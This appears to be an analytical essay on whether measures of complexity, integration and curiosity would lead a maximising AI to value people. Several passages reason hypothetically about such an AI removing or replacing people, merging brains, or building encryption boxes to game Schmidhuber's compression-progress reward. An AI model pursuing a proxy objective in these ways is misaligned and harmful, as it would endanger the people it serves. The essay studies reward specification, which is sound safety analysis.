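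The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the Sun, at its present brightness, gives off as much energy every two years as the Earth has received in four billion. An AI that collected all of the Sun's energy could use it for a single computation, whereas most of the energy that reached the Earth only warmed the air, land and sea. Nobody knows how many unavoidable steps evolution took, so we can't say when the table would become deeper than an organism. But the AI could keep extending the table, which would still fit on a few hard drives.

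No one has proved the depth of either the first kind of table or an organism. The table would be much shallower if someone found a fast method for the problems in it, and the organism would be shallower if someone found a shortcut to its genome. Bennett gave a procedure for producing provably deep strings. It searches all computations up to a time limit and prints the first N-bit string that they are very unlikely to produce. The procedure is impractical because its running time is doubly exponential in N, and N has to be at least a few thousand.

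Bennett called a table of answers "wise" because it makes many other deep objects easy to compute. If y is the table, then D(x/y), the depth of x when the computer is given y, is small for many deep strings x. Wisdom and depth do not always go together, though. Chaitin's omega packs the answers about which programs stop into exponentially fewer digits, but extracting them takes so long that the digits are useless in practice. The digits are also random, and therefore shallow. *Measuring complexity* argues that depth objectively measures the work needed to produce an object, and that it is a mistake to call something valuable just because it took a lot of work. If an AI valued such work, it would have good reason to prefer people to steam, but no reason to prefer them to a long calculation about nothing in particular.

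### The assembly index

The chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed assembly theory, another way to look for evidence of a long history. It replaces the universal computer with a simpler operation, joining two parts. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused.

Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, compare the strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc. The first takes four steps to build, by joining z and b, joining two copies of zb, adding z, and then adding c. The second takes five because it has less repetition. A run of 1,024 identical letters takes only ten steps, because each step can double its length.

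For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021), Marshall, Mathis and colleagues proposed that molecules with a high index practically never form in detectable amounts without life or technology. They modelled random assembly as a path through a branching tree, in which the number of possible products grows at each step. They generated 3 million trees and found that at an index between 15 and 20, the chance of reaching a particular molecule fell to about one in 10²³. That is roughly one molecule per mole, far too little for any instrument to detect.

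They then looked for a way to measure the index in the laboratory. A tandem mass spectrometer selects one kind of molecule, breaks it up and records the masses of the fragments as peaks. Molecules that take more steps to build should break into a greater variety of fragments. In tests on more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index. The researchers used this relationship to estimate the index of molecules in a wide range of mixtures:

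| Group | Samples |
|---|---|
| Biological | *E. coli* bacteria, yeast, peptides from urine, seawater, the natural product Taxol, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky |
| Abiotic | dipeptides, spark-discharge mixtures that imitate the early Earth, products of the sugar-forming formose reaction |
| Inorganic | extracts of quartz, limestone, sandstone and granite |
| Dead | coal, yeast burned at 200 °C and at 400 °C |
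| Blinded | the Murchison meteorite, bay sediment, biological material about 30,000 and 14 million years old |

Only material from living things gave values above about 15. Some of it, including the bay sediment and some of the whisky, scored lower, so a low value doesn't rule out life. A high value also doesn't show that anything is still alive, since Marshall and colleagues reported that the method could detect biological molecules even in the 14-million-year-old material. They also attributed high values to "living (or technological) processes", and *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* counts pharmaceuticals among the signs of technology. An AI with a chemical plant could therefore produce high values without keeping anything alive.

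The threshold may not exclude all nonliving matter either. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* calculated indices for clusters of atoms that form in water and become the building blocks of certain crystals. The most complex clusters, in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, reached 21. Kempes and colleagues answered a similar proposed counterexample by arguing that its indices were calculated for idealised crystal units, whereas defects prevent real materials from containing identical copies. This reply depends on how strictly "identical" is defined. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) describes minerals as a frontier for the theory.

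### The assembly equation

The theory requires copies because a single complicated molecule might form by chance, while thousands of identical ones almost certainly could not. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combined the two quantities in a formula for a collection of objects:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) ÷ N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is its number of copies, N is the total number of objects, and e is about 2.718. They called A the "assembly" of the collection and proposed it as a measure of how much selection was needed to produce the collection. The exponential reflects how fast the number of possible objects grows with each step.

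Noise scores low on this measure. Sharma and colleagues mention that the formose reaction tends to end in tar, a mixture of so many kinds of molecules that there are too few of each to identify. A kind with one copy contributes nothing, since nᵢ − 1 is zero. Steam also scores low because water molecules, though plentiful, have an index close to the minimum.

The formula treats a varied population as harshly as it treats tar. Sharma and colleagues expect the theory to extend beyond molecules, to things such as cell shapes, computer programs and languages. Suppose someone applied it to whole people and whole machines, with 1,000 objects in each collection:

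| Collection | Index of each object | A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different people | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 designs of machine, 10 copies of each | 20 | 4.4 × 10⁸ |
| 1 design, 1,000 copies | 20 | 4.8 × 10⁸ |
| 1 design, 1,000 copies | 30 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

The people score zero however complex they are, because no two are identical. Adding them to the collection of 1,000 machines of index 30 would double N and halve the machines' score, so an AI that maximised A would score higher by removing the people. If we ignored the differences between people and counted them all as copies of one design, they would score very well, but only for what they have in common, so a million clones would score as well as a million individuals.

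*The Physics of Causation* (2026) revises the formula and adds a constant that depends on the kind of object. It keeps the exponential, so adding a few more steps to one design still scores higher than making many different designs.

### The dispute over compression

Hector Zenil and his collaborators argue that the assembly index is a familiar kind of data compression under a new name. Lempel–Ziv compressors, such as the one behind ZIP files, shorten a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. The assembly index closely resembles this because it counts joins while allowing reuse. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) argued that the index is equivalent to the size of an object's smallest grammar, the smallest set of rules that generates the object and nothing else.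 They concluded that the theory adds nothing to Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity as an explanation of selection.

In *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024), Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues cited a correlation of 0.874 between the assembly index and the output of LZW, a Lempel–Ziv compressor. They also reported that ordinary compression separated organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index did on the same data. They argued that molecular length explained the separation and that the assembly theorists had not controlled for it.

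Kempes and colleagues, who include Cronin and Walker, answered with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers, so they have the same letter-by-letter entropy but different indices. Counting successive pairs of letters gives them different entropies, however, so this example is weaker than it looks. The comparison with LZW is better. The run of 1,024 identical letters needs ten joins but about 45 LZW steps, and the gap widens as the run grows. When they shuffled a string of 16 letters 10,000 times, keeping its length and composition fixed, the correlation between the index and LZW was only 0.25. They also proved that calculating the index of a string is NP-complete, whereas LZW is fast.

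Since then, the two sides have moved closer on the mathematics. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) reports that the index of a string equals the size of its smallest straight-line program, a grammar in which each rule joins two parts. This supports the critics' claim about grammars. The paper also confirms that finding the index is NP-complete, so no fast compressor can be expected to calculate it exactly. Kempes and colleagues had already said that the index might match some optimal form of compression, but that this would not invalidate the theory. *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which Walker co-authored, uses grammar algorithms to estimate the index.

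The theory's contribution to biology is less settled. Jaeger's *Assembly Theory* (2024) concluded that the theory has merit but offers no new explanation of evolution. Its supporters are still developing it as a test for life. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning to infer the index from spectra, and notes that careful calibration would make the predictions more reliable. Critics are still publishing too. Pharyngula's *Sunk without a trace* (2026) mentioned a new critique of Cronin that November, though the blogger did not at first recognise his name.

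### Copied noise

The link with grammars matters to an AI because random strings have large grammars. For example, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ (2²⁰⁰⁰) possible DNA strands of 1,000 letters. Each join combines two available parts, and at most 103 parts are available during the first 100 joins. So 100 or fewer joins can produce fewer than 104²⁰⁰ (about 2¹³⁴⁰) different strands. A strand with its letters in random order will therefore almost certainly have an index above 100.

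A single random strand of DNA contributes nothing to A, but laboratories routinely copy DNA by doubling, and 30 doublings turn one strand into a billion. A tube of these copies would have an A of more than e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, although the sequence means nothing. Bennett had used almost the same example, a soup of copied, biologically meaningless DNA, to object to another measure, the amount of information that distant parts of an object share. He rejected that measure because trivial processes can raise it quickly, a weakness the assembly equation shares.

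People would score higher than this tube, because their cells contain many identical copies of much longer strands. The longest human chromosome has about 250 million letters. But most chromosomes of the South American lungfish are each longer than the entire human genome, so the lungfish probably scores higher than we do, even after allowing for its many repeated sequences. An AI could outscore the lungfish just by making a longer random strand and copying it once.

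## Measures of energy flow and integration

Logical depth and the assembly index can be about as high for something dead as for something alive. Two other measures depend on how a physical system operates. Energy rate density is the power flowing through each kilogram of the system, and integrated information is the extent to which the system's parts affect one another. A scan of a person on an unplugged hard drive scores almost zero on both, so neither measure would lead an AI to replace people with records. However, engineered artifacts can score higher than people on both.

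### Power per kilogram

In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson offered energy rate density as a single scale of complexity for everything from galaxies to aircraft. It is the power passing through a system divided by the system's mass. *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (Chaisson, 2011) had explained that he divides by mass because a star handles far more energy than anything alive on Earth but is probably less complex. The Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kg, so its energy rate density is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A person who weighs 65 kg and eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts, or 2 watts per kilogram.

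The table converts Chaisson's figures to watts per kilogram. The one for laptops comes from his sequel, *Energy Rate Density. II* (2011).

| System | W/kg |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants, on average | 0.09 |
| Reptiles | 0.3 |
| Person lying still and fasting | 1.2 |
| Person on an ordinary day | 2 |
| Mammals, on average | 4 |
| Birds | 9 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
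| Human society | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Jet fighters, 1940s to today | 2,600 to 8,200 |

Systems that appeared later in cosmic history tend to score higher, and Chaisson suggests that energy flow helps drive the growth of complexity. The trend may be roughly right as a description of that history. But entries near the bottom of the table count against the measure as a way to favour people, and household appliances count against it more strongly. A 1,000-watt toaster that weighs 1.5 kg scores about 670 W/kg while it is on. That is about 45 times the figure for a human brain, over 500 times that for a resting person, and 3 million times that for the Sun.

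A toaster that runs for five minutes a day averages only 2.3 W/kg over the whole day, about the same as a person. But Chaisson calculates the figure for cars over the hours when people drive them, and an AI that valued energy flow could keep the toaster running all day.

### Why engines and chips score so high

Chaisson accepts the high scores of machines. He argues that culture builds on biology, so its products should typically be more complex than the organisms that made them. Machines also do things that bodies can't, such as flying at high speed or calculating very quickly. He is comfortable with the idea that jet aircraft could be "a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammalian being", and he sees no reason why even vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers should rank below people. He adds that a high score does not make a machine intelligent.

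He attributes the rise in computers' scores to miniaturisation. ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, drew 50 kilowatts and weighed 8.5 tons, which gives it about 6 W/kg. A laptop that draws 60 watts and weighs 2.2 kg scores about 27 W/kg. Each generation of transistors used less power per transistor, but the number of transistors per kilogram grew faster, so the score rose. This explains the numbers, but it also shows that they have little to do with computing, since adding 2.2 kg of lead to the laptop's case would halve its score without changing its calculations.

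The physician Ken Solis points out in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (2023) that Chaisson, in his 2001 book, gave the Pentium II chip a score of about 10 million W/kg and concluded that such chips were more complex than human brains. Chaisson later called figures for single chips "probably futile", because a chip does nothing by itself and the measure works best for whole systems. He still gives a figure for the brain, which also does nothing by itself. Even when the measure is applied only to whole systems, a laptop outscores a person.

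He also holds that every system has an optimal range of energy flow. Below that range it can't sustain itself, and above it the system is destroyed, as when a massive star explodes. This limit would stop an AI from raising a person's score by setting them on fire. The AI could still replace the person with a toaster, because each kind of system has its own range and a toaster is built to withstand 670 W/kg.

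Solis objects that Chaisson's figures include wasted energy, so a more efficient system can look less complex than a wasteful one. Counting only energy that does mechanical work would lower the toaster's score, but electric motors would still score high, because they turn most of their supply into motion and the best ones deliver several thousand watts per kilogram. Solis also calls the argument circular, because Chaisson doesn't check his rankings against any other measure of complexity. Some rankings are odd even among living things. By Chaisson's figures, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can reach 100 W/kg and the soil bacterium *Azotobacter* 1,000, far above any human brain.

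The figure for human society is the most favourable one for people, but it depends on what mass is counted. Chaisson divides the world's power use, about 19 trillion watts, by the mass of the people alone. An AI could therefore double the figure by halving the population while keeping power use the same. Including buildings, roads and vehicles, which weigh roughly a trillion tonnes, would lower the figure to about 0.02 W/kg, less than that for plants.

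*Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (Chaisson, 2022) still uses energy rate density to track how societies develop, which does not require people to have the highest possible score. An AI maximising energy rate density would have little reason to keep people and could replace them with its own hardware. A rack of modern AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so it scores close to 90 W/kg.

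### What Φ measures

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the degree that it is integrated, meaning that its parts affect one another so much that it can't be divided without losing something. The theory measures integration with Φ (phi). An AI that valued consciousness, as Musk hopes, might use Φ to decide which systems are conscious.

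The exact definition has changed several times. The simplified version below is the one Scott Aaronson used in his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*.

1. List the system's elements, each of which is either 0 or 1, and the rule that sets each element's next state from the current ones.
2. Divide the elements into two groups, A and B. Hold B fixed, set the elements of A at random, and calculate the entropy this creates in B's next state. Call the result H(A→B). Do the same in the other direction, and add the two: I(A, B) = H(A→B) + H(B→A).
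3. Do this for every possible division, and find the weakest one, where I(A, B) is smallest relative to the number of elements in the smaller group.
4. Φ is the value of I(A, B) at the weakest division.

Step 3 adjusts for group size because a single element can exchange at most 2 bits with the rest. Without the adjustment, splitting off one element would nearly always look like the weakest division.

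Suppose a system has two elements, and each copies the other's state at every step. Setting one at random makes the other's next state random, so 1 bit crosses in each direction and Φ is 2 bits. If each element keeps its own state instead, nothing crosses and Φ is zero. The sensor in a digital camera also has a Φ of zero. It can record an enormous number of images, but each pixel responds only to the light that falls on it, so cutting the sensor in half would not change what either half records. The kind of variety that gives noise its high entropy therefore does not raise Φ.

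Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain. Even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. The case for a high Φ in people rests on the brain's wiring. The cerebral cortex contains many specialised regions with dense connections between them, so any division would cut many connections. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, but its basic modules have no sideways connections between them. Tononi counts this difference in the theory's favour, because removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, while removing the cortex ends it.

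### Aaronson's grid and Tononi's reply

Aaronson argued that simple circuits can have a higher Φ than any brain. He built his examples from XOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs differ and 0 if they match. One decoded a Reed–Solomon code, a standard method of correcting errors in stored data. Such a circuit can form an expander, a network so well connected that any division into two large parts cuts a number of wires proportional to the number of gates, n. Its Φ can therefore be proportional to n.

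The argument also works with a square grid instead of an expander. If the grid has √n gates on each side, a cut down the middle crosses about √n wires, so Φ is about √n. But in a single line of gates, a cut near the middle breaks only one or two connections, so Φ stays tiny however long the line is.

The formula lets us compare these circuits with a brain. The number of bits crossing a division can't exceed the number of elements in the whole system. If we treat each of the brain's 86 billion neurons as an element that is either on or off, the brain's Φ can't exceed 86 billion bits. An expander of a few hundred billion gates could reach that. The gates would need a few trillion transistors, roughly as many as the largest AI chips now contain, although the long connections would take up much more room. A plain grid would need about 7 × 10²¹ gates, which would cover an area the size of Singapore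 at the density of today's chips. A bigger grid would always score higher, with no upper limit on Φ.

Tononi answered with a 14-page essay, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider", which Aaronson discussed and quoted at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that, according to his theory, a large enough expander of XOR gates is conscious, and so is a plain square grid. He said that scientists shouldn't reject a theory because it offends common sense, since it was once common sense that the Sun went round the Earth. He also tried to make the conscious grid more plausible. Someone who stares at a blank wall is aware of a vast number of points and of how far apart they are, and Tononi thinks that a grid is the kind of physical structure that creates such an experience, whether its elements are on or off.

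Aaronson replied that a definition of consciousness has to get the clear cases right before anyone can trust it on the hard ones. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, physicists would conclude that it didn't measure temperature. A theory that makes a mesh of XOR gates more conscious than a person fails the same test, as does a scale of complexity that ranks a toaster above a brain. He added that Tononi himself relied on common sense when he assumed that the cerebellum isn't conscious. The argument from the blank wall would also apply to a line of gates, because a person looking at a rope is aware of many points in order along it, yet the theory gives such a line almost no Φ.

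Aaronson's reply is stronger on whether Φ measures consciousness, but an AI's choice between people and grids doesn't depend on who is right, because both men agree that the grid scores high. An AI that maximised Φ would fill the available space with grids. These would be minds if Tononi is right, though they might experience little more than empty space, and there would be no minds at all if Aaronson is right.

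A different formula might avoid the problem. Pruss (2024) argues in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right* that Φ fails even as a measure of integration. This leaves open whether a better measure would exclude the grid. Aaronson saw no way to derive Φ from the theory's postulates, and asked why it should consider only divisions into two parts and not three. However, nobody can assess what a replacement would favour until someone specifies it.

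The theory also has an exclusion rule: when several systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* notes that if the members of a group communicated so intensely that the group's Φ exceeded their own, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. According to the theory, an AI that tried to raise Φ by wiring people's brains together could therefore turn them into parts of one larger mind.

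### Why an ordinary computer has little Φ

Φ depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and a computer's parts are connected in much the same way whatever program it runs. At any moment, most of its memory cells are holding their values, while the processor reads and changes a few at a time through narrow channels. Setting half the memory to random values would barely affect the next state of the other half. Cutting the connections between the halves would therefore change little, so Φ is low.

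This remains true if the program simulates a brain in perfect detail. The simulated neurons are numbers in memory, and one influences another only because the processor fetches the first number, does some arithmetic and writes the result elsewhere. The theory allows larger elements and longer time steps, but it counts a group of parts as a single element only if the group is itself well integrated, and a block of memory cells is not. Measuring over a longer period, such as a simulated millisecond, therefore doesn't change the conclusion, even though the numbers could then be said to affect one another just as neurons do.

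A related argument shows that two systems can behave identically but differ sharply in Φ. SelfAwarePatterns' *The unfolding argument* (2019) discusses a paper that used this argument against integrated information theory. Suppose a network with feedback loops runs for 1,000 steps. It can be replaced by a row of 1,000 copies of the network, with the loops removed and each copy sending its signals to the next. The row gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but its signals only travel forwards. Tononi's later versions of Φ allow connections to be cut in a single direction, so a system without loops has a Φ of exactly zero. The critics concluded that the theory is unscientific, because the two networks would give identical answers to any question about their experience and no experiment on behaviour could show that only one was conscious.

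This insensitivity to behaviour is an advantage for someone who hopes that an AI will keep living people. Most of the measures discussed so far would give an AI no reason to prefer a living brain to a detailed simulation of it, whereas Φ is far higher for the brain than for a simulation on conventional hardware. But a computer whose physical circuits had the same connections as the brain's neurons could have as much Φ as the brain, and an AI free to design the circuits would have no reason to copy a brain when a larger grid or expander would score higher.

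### The current theory and the tests of 2025

Tononi and his colleagues published version 4.0 of the theory in 2023. This version calculates Φ differently, by adding up the causes and effects that a system's parts specify and the ways these overlap, so the figures above don't apply to it. But the theory's supporters still regard grids as a source of spatial experience, and still deny that a conventional computer simulating a person would be conscious.

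In 2025, *Nature* published a test that supporters of integrated information theory and of a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, had designed together. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible. Activity in some of these areas lasted as long as the image, but the researchers did not find the predicted synchronisation. Some of the rival theory's predictions also failed.

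These results weaken one argument for linking consciousness to the wiring at the back of the cortex. They don't show how much Φ a person has, because the study didn't measure it. An AI that used Φ could prove from the layout of a regular circuit that the circuit's Φ was high, but it would have to estimate the Φ of a human brain.

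## Measures of what an observer can learn

Energy rate density and Φ give an object the same score no matter who examines it. In everyday speech, whether something is "interesting" also depends on the observer. A chess opening can absorb a beginner, bore a master and mean nothing to a baby. Some researchers have therefore defined interest as a relation between an object and a learner, which is also the natural way to read Musk's wish for a "maximally curious" AI. The better measures of this kind give low scores to empty rooms and to random static. They give people a high score only while the observer still has something to learn from them, so the score would fall if an AI learned about people faster than they changed, which may happen.

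### Prediction error and the noisy television

The simplest of these measures is prediction error. An observer assigns a probability to everything it might see next. If it gave probability p to what it then sees, its error is log₂(1/p) bits. The error is 0 bits for an event it was certain would happen and about 10 bits for one it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Schmidhuber dates his first curious system to 1990 in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008). It rewarded an artificial agent in proportion to its prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something left to learn. This assumption fails for noise, because an agent that seeks errors has no reason to stop watching television static, which never becomes predictable.

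In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this with curiosity-driven agents in a simulated maze that had a reward at its far end. They put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that changed the channel to a random picture, which the agents couldn't predict. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal reliably after long training. An earlier method tried to avoid distractions by predicting only what the agent's own actions affect. That excludes leaves blowing in the wind, but it doesn't exclude the television, because the agent's own action changes the channel.

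Later methods aim to separate what the agent has not yet learned from what nobody could learn. In one, also by Burda and colleagues, the agent predicts the output of a fixed neural network with random weights when it is given the current picture. The picture fully determines the output, so the error falls as the agent becomes familiar with pictures of that kind. Another method trains several predictors and rewards the agent for finding things for which their predictions differ. For static, the predictions all settle on the same average, so the reward disappears. Other researchers subtract an estimate of the unavoidable error from the reward.

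An AI that maximised plain prediction error would prefer static to people. Learning would strengthen this preference, because the AI would make fewer errors about people as it came to understand them, while static would remain just as unpredictable.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose the observer gives each hypothesis h the probability P(h) before the observation and Q(h) after it. The gain is

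Σ Q(h) log₂ (Q(h) ÷ P(h))

summed over all the hypotheses. Statisticians know this quantity as the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two sets of beliefs.

If an observer knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed and thinks both are equally likely, the observer gives heads a probability of 3/4 before the first toss.

| What the observer sees | Prediction error (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
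|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Tails on the first toss | 2 | 1 |
| Any toss after a tail | 1 | 0 |

After one tail, the observer knows that the coin is fair. Each later toss still carries 1 bit of surprise, but the observer learns nothing from it, so information gain passes the test of the noisy television. Schmidhuber and his collaborators used information gain as a curiosity reward in 1995. In 2005, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi found that it explained some patterns in human gaze better than earlier approaches did.

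The expected total gain can't exceed the entropy of the observer's starting beliefs, which is 1 bit for the coin. If an AI's hypotheses are about the general rules of human behaviour, it can therefore learn only a fixed amount from people on average, and a faster learner reaches that amount sooner. Hypotheses about how people will change would raise the total, but the AI could gain that extra information no faster than people changed.

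The measure also excludes noise only if someone has decided which hypotheses count. If one of them is "the next dot on the screen will be white", each dot of static gives the observer 1 bit of information, and the television is as attractive as before.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's preferred measure doesn't need a list of hypotheses. The observer stores its whole history of observations, h, and keeps improving the program that compresses it. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to store h with compressor p, including the length of p itself. When the observer replaces an old compressor with a new one, its reward is

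progress = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both compressors have to work on the same history, because otherwise the reward would depend on how much data had arrived in the meantime. The length of p has to count because otherwise a compressor that contained a copy of the history would seem to need no space to store it.

Suppose an observer films 10,000 falling objects and records 100 positions for each, at 8 bits per position, for a total of 8 million bits. The observer then discovers the law of free fall. Each object now takes perhaps 32 bits for the starting point and 1 bit per position for measurement error, or 1.32 million bits in all. If the law takes 1,000 bits to write down, the progress is about 6.7 million bits. Filming another 10,000 objects would bring almost no further reward, since the observer could already use the law to compress the new records.

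Data is interesting when it has regularities that the observer can find but hasn't found yet. An agent in a dark room makes no progress because its history is already compressed as far as possible, and an agent watching static makes none because random data can't be compressed.

### Schmidhuber on art, science and the future of AI

Schmidhuber distinguishes interest from beauty. Of several similar things, the most beautiful to a given observer is the one the observer can store in the fewest bits. A person who has seen many faces can store a new one as a list of differences from a typical face, so a face close to the typical one takes few bits. Schmidhuber describes interest as the rate of change of beauty, so a thing is interesting while the number of bits needed to store it is still falling. A beautiful face can be boring if that number has stopped falling.

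Schmidhuber applies this to music. Someone choosing a song will pick one that is new to them but familiar enough for them to learn its patterns. A song they have just heard ten times holds no more surprises, and they can't follow one that is too strange. People who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than others do, which fits this account. Scientists seek the same reward by designing experiments that reveal simple laws, but they can state the regularity they have found, while someone moved by a painting often can't. Schmidhuber also noticed that he grinned whenever he got better at juggling three balls.

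Most of this evidence is anecdotal, as *Driven by Compression Progress* acknowledges when it proposes experiments to test whether people enjoy themselves most when their predictions are improving fastest. The theory also does not try to explain pleasures with other causes, such as a song someone associates with a first kiss. Even if it fully explained science and art, it would show only that a curious AI would do science and art. The AI would need a further reason to keep other scientists and artists alive.

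Schmidhuber does not expect AIs' interest in people to last. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs will be "super interested" in people for as long as they don't understand life and civilisation, but will later be much more interested in one another. He repeated this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, saying of life, "Once they understand it, they lose interest." He expects AIs to move out into space, because nearly all the sunlight in the solar system misses the Earth, and to have little to do with us. He finds this reassuring because it gives people "some sort of protection through lack of interest".

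People would then be safe because the AI no longer cared about them, which is nearly the opposite of Musk's argument. Schmidhuber's reasoning relies on the AI having no use for the Earth, although he also expects AIs to expand until they fill the visible universe. When The Hindu asked him whether people could die out as the Neanderthals did, he said no and pointed out that there are still plenty of frogs. He conceded that humans have exterminated many species by accident.

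His forecast follows from his measure. An observer can gain no more from a fixed history than the number of bits the history took up at the start. To gain more, the observer needs people to produce regularities it doesn't already know. A very fast typist manages about 10 characters a second, and each new character carries only about 1 bit to a reader who knows English well, so later discoveries could save at most about 10 bits for each second of typing. If all eight billion people typed at that speed without a break, the observer could save at most 8 × 10¹⁰ bits for each second they typed.

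People do more than type, and their bodies have many regularities that scientists have not yet found. But much of that biology is common to everyone, so an AI would need to learn it only once.

### The encryption box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, raised the best-known objection to Schmidhuber's measure during questions after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He suggested that an AI with the goal of maximising it would build devices that encrypt very regular data and later disclose the key.

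Imagine a box that holds a string of 10⁹ bits, 01 repeated half a billion times. It picks a 256-bit key at random, encrypts the string and shows the result to the AI. A cipher can do this by stretching the key into 10⁹ random-looking bits and reversing each bit of the message wherever the stretched key has a 1. Without the key, the AI can't tell the output from coin tosses, so it has to store all 10⁹ bits. The box then displays the key. The AI can now replace the stored output with this description:

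- the key, 256 bits;
- the instruction "print 01 half a billion times", perhaps 100 bits;
- a program for the cipher, perhaps 10,000 bits.

The progress is 10⁹ minus about 10,400 bits, or 99.999% of the maximum. The box can then start again with a new key. The AI already has the cipher and the pattern, so it needs little more than the 256 bits of the key for the second round. Unlike a song or a person, the box doesn't become boring with familiarity, because knowing a thousand old keys doesn't help the AI guess the next one.

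Encryption is also fast. One core of an ordinary processor can encrypt about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, so three cores would supply more than the 8 × 10¹⁰ bits a second from eight billion people typing without rest.

*Taking the AI's Perspective* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a similar device that produces complicated data from a simple seed and then reveals the seed. It accepts that paying people to do science and art would satisfy the AI's goal far better than watching static, but criticises Schmidhuber for stopping there and never looking for what would satisfy the goal best. The measure has no term for how hollow the device seems to a human.

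The objection applies to an AI that has no other goal. Schmidhuber's design rewards the agent both for compression progress and for reaching external goals that its designers choose, and he treats curiosity mainly as an aid to reaching those goals. Designers could make protecting people one of them, but then, as with Musk's instruction to Grok, the protection wouldn't come from curiosity.

### Attempts to exclude the box

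The box scores well only if the observer's computing power is limited. An observer with unlimited power could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys (about 10⁷⁷) and find the one that turns the output into a simple pattern. It would then have a short description before the box displayed the key, so seeing the key would not shorten the description further. At 10¹⁸ keys a second, the search would take more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe. Removing the limit would also leave people with no value under this measure, because an observer that immediately finds the shortest description of everything never makes any progress.

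Taking the observer's computing time into account is more realistic. *Driven by Compression Progress* includes a version of the measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the description, so halving the time lowers the total by 1 bit. If decrypting the data takes ten times as long as copying it, the extra time adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, while decryption shortens the description by nearly 10⁹ bits. Adding 1 bit per step instead would cancel that reduction. It would also cancel the reward for most of physics, where applying a short law often takes a great deal of calculation.

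The measure could instead reward only the progress that the observer works out for itself, which would exclude any progress that comes from being given the key. But the AI could then build boxes with weaker keys and search for the keys itself. A 30-bit key has about 10⁹ possible values. An AI that tested a billion a second, checking each against only the first few hundred bits of the output, would find the right one within about a second and save almost as much as before.

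A rule against data that the AI has produced itself would also exclude the box, unless the AI got someone else to build it. But scientists produce data whenever they run an experiment, and the rule would remove "create" from Schmidhuber's definition of curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" surprising regular data.

### Rewarding only reusable structure

Epiplexity, the length of the best program that an observer with limited computing time could use to predict the data, does exclude Yudkowsky's box. Finzi and colleagues proved that when a pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into n bits, the following holds for any observer with a realistic amount of time:

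random part > n − 2 − nε

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the observer's tiny advantage over guessing. Before the key appears, the box's output therefore counts as nearly 10⁹ bits of noise with almost no structure. Afterwards, the best program consists of the cipher, the pattern and the key. Each further round adds only the new key, so a box that was worth 10⁹ bits of compression progress is worth 256 bits of structure, and those are random too.

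An AI that wanted structure could invent games instead. The rules of chess are short, and AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone. As Finzi and colleagues point out, it learned megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. Neither Shannon entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity counts this as new information, because a short program produced all of it. Epiplexity is meant to count it. There are far more possible games than people have ever played, and an AI could move on to a new one whenever it mastered the last.

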